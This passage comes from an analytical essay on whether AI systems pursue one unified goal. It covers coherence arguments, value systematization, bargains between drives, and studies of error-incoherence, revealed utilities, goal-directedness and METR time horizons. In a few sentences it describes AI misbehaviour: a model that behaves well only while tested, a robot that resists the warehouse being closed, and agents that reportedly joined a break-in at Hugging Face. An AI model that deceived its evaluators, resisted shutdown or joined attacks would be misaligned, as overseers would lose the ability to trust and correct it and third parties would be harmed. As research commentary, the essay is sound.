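Suppose that on half of all evenings David and John have a mushroom pizza and someone offers to swap it for anchovy, and on the other half they have anchovy and someone offers to swap it for pepperoni. If both keep their vetoes, they refuse every trade. David's average score is (1 + 3)/2 = 2, and John's is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. Suppose instead that John gives up his veto on the first trade in return for David giving up his on the second. They still eat anchovy half the time, but pepperoni replaces mushroom the other half. David's average rises to 2.5 and John's to 2.

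If one offer comes more often than the other, the contract needs a random element. Suppose the pepperoni offer comes on three evenings out of four and the anchovy offer on the fourth. If both men always drop their vetoes, David's average falls from 2.5 to 2.25, so he won't sign. But if John always drops his veto and David drops his with probability one third, the amount of anchovy again stays the same, David's average rises to 2.75, and John's rises from 1.25 to 1.5.

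When both vetoes are gone, the committee ranks sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. That ranking is complete, so one utility function describes it. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a group of utility maximizers has an incentive to turn itself into a single utility maximizer.

Thornley replied that the members miss out only because they judge each trade in isolation. If they foresaw a pepperoni offer after the anchovy offer, they could accept both and get from mushroom to pepperoni without a contract, leaving their preferences incomplete. If they can't see ahead, they don't know what they are missing, so they have no reason to change. He acknowledged that an outside designer who sees the whole pattern might complete their preferences for them, and that gradient descent might make this hard to avoid.

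Another obstacle, which Wentworth and Lorell point out, is that two members with different beliefs about future offers may not find terms that suit both, though they think bets or insurance might help. Contracts also take effort to arrange, and each member may hide what terms they would accept. Some choices are also irreversible. Two people on a sinking boat might both gain on average from agreeing who takes the only place in a lifeboat, but no later trade can compensate the one left behind.

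In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker answers the market example differently, saying the original argument was that you won't be able to beat a sufficiently good optimizer, not that every system with unbeatable prices is an optimizer. This is a fair correction, but it means that failing to extract money from a system is only weak evidence that the system has one objective.

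In trained networks, gradient descent could take the place of the contract. If the two members are drives in a network and the training reward is the sum of their scores, trading mushroom for anchovy raises the reward from 3 to 4, and trading anchovy for pepperoni raises it from 4 to 5. Training would therefore weaken both drives' vetoes without any agreement between them. Any other fixed weighting of the scores would also push toward a complete ranking, though perhaps a different one.

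This is the best version of the coherence argument for this question because it identifies a process that could merge the drives. But, as before, training weakens a veto only if it includes offers that the veto blocks. Training could also produce the right trades by adjusting the two drives until they balanced, without building anything to govern them.

### A model of the world is not a goal

Richens and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent able to reach a sufficiently varied range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that someone could recover this model from the agent's choices alone.

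The recovery works by offering the agent goals that amount to bets. Suppose a ramp in the warehouse is slippery, and nobody knows how often the robot reaches the top. An inspector sets a task of 100 attempts that the robot can complete in one of two ways, by reaching the top at most $k$ times or by reaching it more than $k$ times. The robot must choose between them with its first move. If it switches from "more than $k$" to "at most $k$" when $k$ reaches about 70, it must in effect expect to get up the ramp about 70% of the time. The estimate becomes more accurate as the agent gets better and can handle longer goals. An agent that only has to succeed at the next step need not have such a model.

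This makes it harder to believe that a highly flexible robot could run entirely on a short list of reflexes. But the theorem concerns an agent that receives its goals as input, much like the retargetable planner Wentworth expects, and it doesn't restrict where those goals come from. A parcel drive and a charging drive could take turns using the same model of the ramp, and the inspector would recover the same 70% in either case. The model might also be spread through the network's responses to many different goals, with no separate part that an engineer could identify.

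### Could a mixed system become a unified one?

Even if gradient descent leaves a system with several objectives, the system might not stay that way. In the comments on nostalgebraist's post, Vladimir Nesov argues that it would eventually build or become a wrapper-mind, which has one fixed goal. His main reason is that a system without one clear goal wastes some of the resources it manages, and on the scale of the universe the waste would be enormous. Nesov doesn't think human values have this fixed form, but he expects that people, or AIs much like them, would benefit from building something whose values do.

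Alex Turner asked whether the pressure toward a single goal was supposed to come from gradient descent or from the networks themselves. Nesov replied that he had been giving the standard reasons for two separate claims, and that citing them didn't mean he thought they were relevant. Turner's question is still a good one, because a system of drives trying to build a successor with one fixed goal would first have to choose that goal. Its drives would then be in the same position as David and John, and each could lose badly under a poorly drafted contract.

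Ngo describes one way an agent's values could merge without a successor. In what he calls value systematization, an agent comes to represent its values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. A person might at first value kindness, honesty and fairness separately, then decide that they matter only because they make people happier. The warehouse robot might come to treat delivering parcels and charging its battery as two ways of keeping the warehouse running.

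Some pressures plausibly favor replacing many specific values with one broad value. A broad value takes less space to represent than a long list, and it can resolve conflicts between items on the list. The replacement could also go wrong without anyone noticing, because a broad value can produce the same behavior as the specific ones throughout training and quite different behavior elsewhere. For example, a robot whose broad value was to keep the warehouse running might resist closing it for the night.

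But systematization may remain incomplete. The pressure toward compact representations may be weak, as the debate over search suggested. Many people see the appeal of a simple moral theory and still reject it when it conflicts with something they feel strongly about. In Ngo's coalitional agency, too, the drive to systematize has to bargain with an agent's other goals.

### A merger or a lasting bargain

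The main alternative is that the parts reach a settlement and keep it. One of nostalgebraist's commenters imagined two AIs, one with the goal of making paperclips and the other with the goal of making staples. The paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning a war between them, but because war is wasteful, they would divide the universe 60 to 40 instead. From outside, this might look like the work of one planner whose goals include both.

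A planner that simply weighted the two shares 60 to 40 would make only paperclips, just as one person got the whole cake in Ngo's example, so it would be easy to tell apart from the bargain. But let $x$ be the share of resources that goes to paperclips. A planner that maximized

$$0.6\ln x + 0.4\ln(1-x)$$

would choose $x = 0.6$, exactly the division the two AIs agreed on. Someone who had seen only how the resources were divided couldn't tell which they were looking at.

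Changing the balance of power is more informative. If the staple side became much stronger, a planner with a fixed utility function would have no reason to change the division, while two parties whose agreement depended on their relative strength would renegotiate. In a network, engineers could strengthen the component behind one drive and see whether the exchange rate between parcels and charge changed. The rate would probably also change in a single planner if they had altered the weight that planner gives to charge, so they would first need to show that the component was a separate drive, for instance by finding that it could still produce charging with the planner disabled.

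A second test varies the history and keeps the present situation the same. David and John refuse to swap between mushroom and anchovy, so they end up with whichever they had first. A robot with one utility function over outcomes would make the same choice however it had arrived. Engineers could bring the robot to the same spot by two different routes, with the same charge and parcels, and offer it the same options each time. The routes must not give it different information about the warehouse, since a single optimizer would respond to that as well.

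Systematization, by contrast, predicts that the robot will act on its broader value in cases its old values don't cover. Suppose a pipe bursts in an unused corner of the building, where it doesn't affect the robot's deliveries or its charge. A robot that cared only about delivering and charging would go past the leak, even if it balanced those two goals perfectly. A robot that had come to value a working warehouse might report the leak or block off the area.

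The most direct evidence on Nesov's claim would be how a system shapes another system when given the chance. Researchers could let an agent write the scoring rule for its successor and compare that rule with the agent's own choices. If the agent repeatedly replaced a loose set of aims with one fixed score, and no instruction or training example had suggested doing so, that would support Nesov. A rule that kept several aims and gave each a veto would support the idea of a lasting bargain.

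If a system's parts struck a bargain that no change in power could reopen, its behavior would be practically impossible to distinguish from that of a system with a single objective. The difference would lie in whatever enforces the bargain. The commenter interstice thought this difference could still matter when designers make mistakes, because a small error in a single utility function might destroy everything people value, while human-like parts with slightly flawed designs might still reach a bargain that people could live with. This is an intuition, and it depends on the parts already caring about roughly the right things.

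## How consistently do current models pursue goals?

Researchers can't yet trace a large language model's decisions the way they traced the Sokoban network's plans, but they can give the model the same task many times and check whether it behaves as though it had the same goal each time. AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that people are intelligent but "a hot mess", and that very intelligent AI systems might be too. His evidence was a small survey in which five people ranked 60 AI models, organisms, famous people and institutions by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

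These rankings are only impressions. One reader of the essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* commented that an agent can seem less coherent while being more goal-directed.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced impressions with measurements. They split a model's error on a task into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

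Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how widely the results scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

Suppose three warehouse robots are supposed to stop exactly on a mark, and each tries many times. Positions are in centimetres past the mark:

| Where the robot stops | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
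|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always at 5 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| At 1 or 7, equally often | 16 | 9 | 25 | 0.36 |
| At −5 or 5, equally often | 0 | 25 | 25 | 1 |

All three have the same average squared error. The first behaves like a system that aims competently at the wrong spot, and the third like one that aims at the right spot but misses at random.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), 500 software problems from SWE-bench, and safety questions, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. They collected at least 30 attempts at each question. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the split designed for probabilities, which works on the same principle.

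### Longer reasoning and larger models

On every task, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer-than-median reasoning were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were substantially more incoherent.

This comparison rules out differences in difficulty between questions as the explanation, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes the inconsistency. Some questions may have one wrong answer that takes a short argument to justify and several that take a long one. Longer attempts would then end in more varied mistakes because of how the questions are built.

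Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were less incoherent on easy questions but tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, because bias fell faster than variance there. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

Averaging several attempts makes errors more consistent because it reduces variance without changing bias. If the second robot in the table could average nine stopping points, its variance would fall from 9 to 1 and its error-incoherence from 0.36 to about 0.06. Averaging works for answers to questions, but it can't undo an action a robot has already taken, such as driving into a wall.

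### Training a network to imitate an optimizer

One experiment bears more directly on learned optimizers. Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimizer that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. They then let each network take 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger networks ended closer to the lowest point, and bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

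That reading depends on what variance means here. The networks always took their most likely next step, so the same starting point led to the same end point, and the variance came from differences between starting points. If the starting points surrounded the target, a network that always stopped a little short would stop on a different side each time. Those errors would average out to almost no bias and count as variance, even though the network had the same fault every time.

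The experiment also can't show whether gradient descent tends to produce optimizers, because the researchers trained the networks to copy one. Each network received only its current position as input and predicted the next step, which makes it closer to a feedback controller than to a planner.

### Inconsistent errors need not mean inconsistent goals

The forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the most detailed criticism, argues that the share of error due to variance is weak evidence of whether a system pursues a goal. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence of at least 0.999, yet it would hardly ever miss its target. A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything would score 0, which counts as perfectly coherent.

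In the comments on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, members of the research team agreed that the term "coherence" had caused confusion, and one suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They also revised their blog post, which now describes the link between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. But they defended the measure, arguing that AI companies work to reduce total error and that it is still worth knowing what the remaining errors will look like.

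Another commenter gave the best argument for the measure's relevance. A skilled planner with the wrong objective should fail in the same way each time, just as the warehouse robot with the wrong goal always delivers to the east wall. If a capable model's failures are scattered, this is some evidence against a single optimizer with a fixed wrong goal. The same commenter called the paper's evidence on this "extremely weak", which seems right, because scattered failures have several other explanations:

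- A model might settle on a different goal in each attempt and pursue it competently. If ten robots went to each of three wrong docks, their results would scatter widely even though every robot had kept to one goal throughout. The commenter who defended the measure thought such a system would be unstable, since whatever made it change goals between attempts might also make it change during one.
- Varying one's behavior can be the best strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who never varies is easy to beat. This matters less for the paper's own tasks, where each multiple-choice question has a single correct answer.
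- A model might lose track of its instructions. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that this causes most of the inconsistency in long tasks, while the model's values stay intact. It offers no data, but it does propose a test, which is to repeat the relevant information just before the decision and see whether the error disappears.

A model that deliberately behaved well during testing would be harder still to detect. The research team said that a deceptive model would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. But that bias would appear only if the test included situations where the model acts on its hidden goal. On other tests, the model would make ordinary mistakes, which could be as scattered as an honest model's.

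### Preferences that fit a single ranking

Other research points toward more consistency. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and had each model choose the one it preferred. The researchers asked each question in both orders and combined the answers.

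They then looked for a set of utilities that would predict the choices. In their model, each outcome has an average utility, $m$, and a variance, $v$, which allows for noisy answers. To compare outcomes 1 and 2, they divide the gap between the averages by the combined noise:

$$z = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{v_1 + v_2}}$$

The chance that the model chooses outcome 1 is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If the two outcomes have average utilities of 2 and 1 and each has a variance of 0.5, $z$ is 1 and the model should choose outcome 1 about 84% of the time.

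These utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer preference cycles, like the warehouse robot's circle of parking bays. Answering by coin flip would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. The rate in the largest models was below 1%. Larger models' preferences between gambles also came closer to following expected utility, the formula at the center of the coherence theorems.

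Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time. This is well above chance if there are many options, but the ranking still doesn't explain many of their answers.

In the paper's forced-choice questions, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. When asked directly, the same model may deny valuing one country's people over another's, so the consistency of its forced choices may not extend to what it says in conversation.

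### How stable are these preferences?

Critics of this method have focused on the order of the options, because some models favor whichever comes first. Combining the results from both orders turns this habit into a near tie. That is reasonable if the model is indifferent, since someone forced to choose between two equal options might always take the first. But a forced choice can't distinguish indifference from Thornley's preferential gaps unless researchers also add a small bonus to one option and check whether the model then consistently chooses it.

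*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) measured the effect of the habit of choosing an option for its position across 20 models. In its Quora data, more capable models had fewer preference cycles, with a correlation of −0.67, or −0.60 without the models that most strongly favored one position. In its data from GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, removing such models left a correlation of only −0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance. The paper argues for using the unfiltered results because preferences with cycles are incoherent whatever causes them. This is sensible for describing behavior, but a habit of picking the first option is not evidence of how a model's goals are organized.

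The phrasing of the question is another source of instability. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines dollar-value judgments that models make on a person's behalf. For example, if a model says that one apartment is worth $1,000 a month to someone and another is worth $1,300, it should also say that $300 a month would make up for getting the first. The paper finds that such judgments are not reliably consistent. They concern somebody else's preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about a model's own.

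A more basic question is whether the preferences affect what a model does. The forum post *Do LLMs have desires* points out that people show what they value by working for it, and that choosing between two options gives a model no chance to do so. It suggests telling a model that doing well on a task will bring about some outcome, then checking whether it does better when it prefers that outcome.

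*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5, in four areas: religion, animals, countries and policy. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of choices not used in the fitting, and at least 88.9% in every case. But the paper also reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behavior, as the preferences failed to work as incentives.

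An outermost optimizer's objective should affect how the system acts, so this gap is important evidence against treating the ranking as that objective. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model that already did its best on every task would have no extra effort to give. The ranking could also come largely from text in the training data. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utilities resemble one another more, and they suspect this is because the models' training data overlaps. A model can reproduce a consistent set of opinions from its training data without using them to choose its actions.

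### Does a model use its abilities for the goal it is given?

Failure at a task can come from lack of ability as well as lack of a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

$$\text{GD} = \frac{R - R_0}{R^* - R_0}$$

where $R$ is the agent's average score, $R_0$ is the score from random actions, and $R^*$ is the score it would get if it used its abilities fully. They estimated $R^*$ by testing the necessary skills separately.

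In one task, a model had to choose two blocks that would make the tallest possible tower. It could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements were noisy. If random pairs averaged 15 cm and the model measured well enough to average 17 cm, but its towers averaged only 16 cm, its goal-directedness would be 0.5 because it achieved half the possible gain. A model that measured badly could still score 1 by making full use of its limited skill.

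Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most scored below 1. All took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable.

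The shortfall doesn't necessarily mean that a model has weak goals. Everitt and colleagues measured only how well models pursued the goal in the prompt, and developers may also have trained these models to keep answers short and finish quickly. A model could take too few measurements because a drive toward brevity competes with the task, or because a single optimizer weighs accuracy against length.

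A later study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), changed the agent's surroundings as well as its task. The agent coped with changes that left the difficulty the same and with tasks that required an intermediate goal, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behavior. The account based on drives predicts this sensitivity, although an optimizer unsure what its instructions meant might also respond to such cues.

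### Longer tasks in 2026

The main studies of error-incoherence, utilities and goal-directedness all used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models can keep working toward a set goal for much longer. METR, an organization that tests AI agents, measures this with a "time horizon", which is the time skilled humans need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated this at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the most goal-directed models in the tower tests, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is about the most that METR's current tasks can measure reliably.

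Suppose that a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work. A one-hour horizon then means that it fails half the time in a single hour, while a 16-hour horizon means that it fails only about 4% of the time per hour, because $0.96^{16}$ is roughly one half. This calculation is a simplification, since in practice models also notice and repair mistakes.

Models can also persistently pursue goals that nobody assigned them. METR's August 2026 investigation of a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face found that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined the attack.

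This record makes it hard to argue that capable models are too inconsistent to pursue anything for long. But it doesn't contradict the main finding of Hägele and colleagues, because total error can fall steeply while the remaining errors become more scattered, and time horizons don't measure whether failures are scattered or systematic.

### Why consistency doesn't identify the structure

An outermost optimizer can be less consistent than a collection of drives. Suppose a warehouse robot with one objective compares two plans that would deliver 10.0 and 10.1 parcels on average. If its estimate for each plan has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 parcel, the formula from *Utility Engineering* gives it about a 47% chance of picking the worse plan. Its choices will look almost random, even though they all serve the same objective. A robot that runs on drives will make the same choice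 whenever it sees the same cues.

Long tasks are also ambiguous because a language model can usually see its instructions and its own notes throughout the job. At each step, it could compare the current state of the work with the instructions and reduce the difference, as a feedback controller does. The goal would then stay steady because it is written in the text, and the network would not need a lasting objective of its own.

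Researchers could test where a model gets its goal by removing the instructions and notes partway through a job, or by replacing the stated goal with a different one. A model that switched at once would be getting its goal from the text. If it kept working toward the original goal, its internal signals would have to carry that goal, and researchers could look for it with the probes and interventions that worked on smaller networks.
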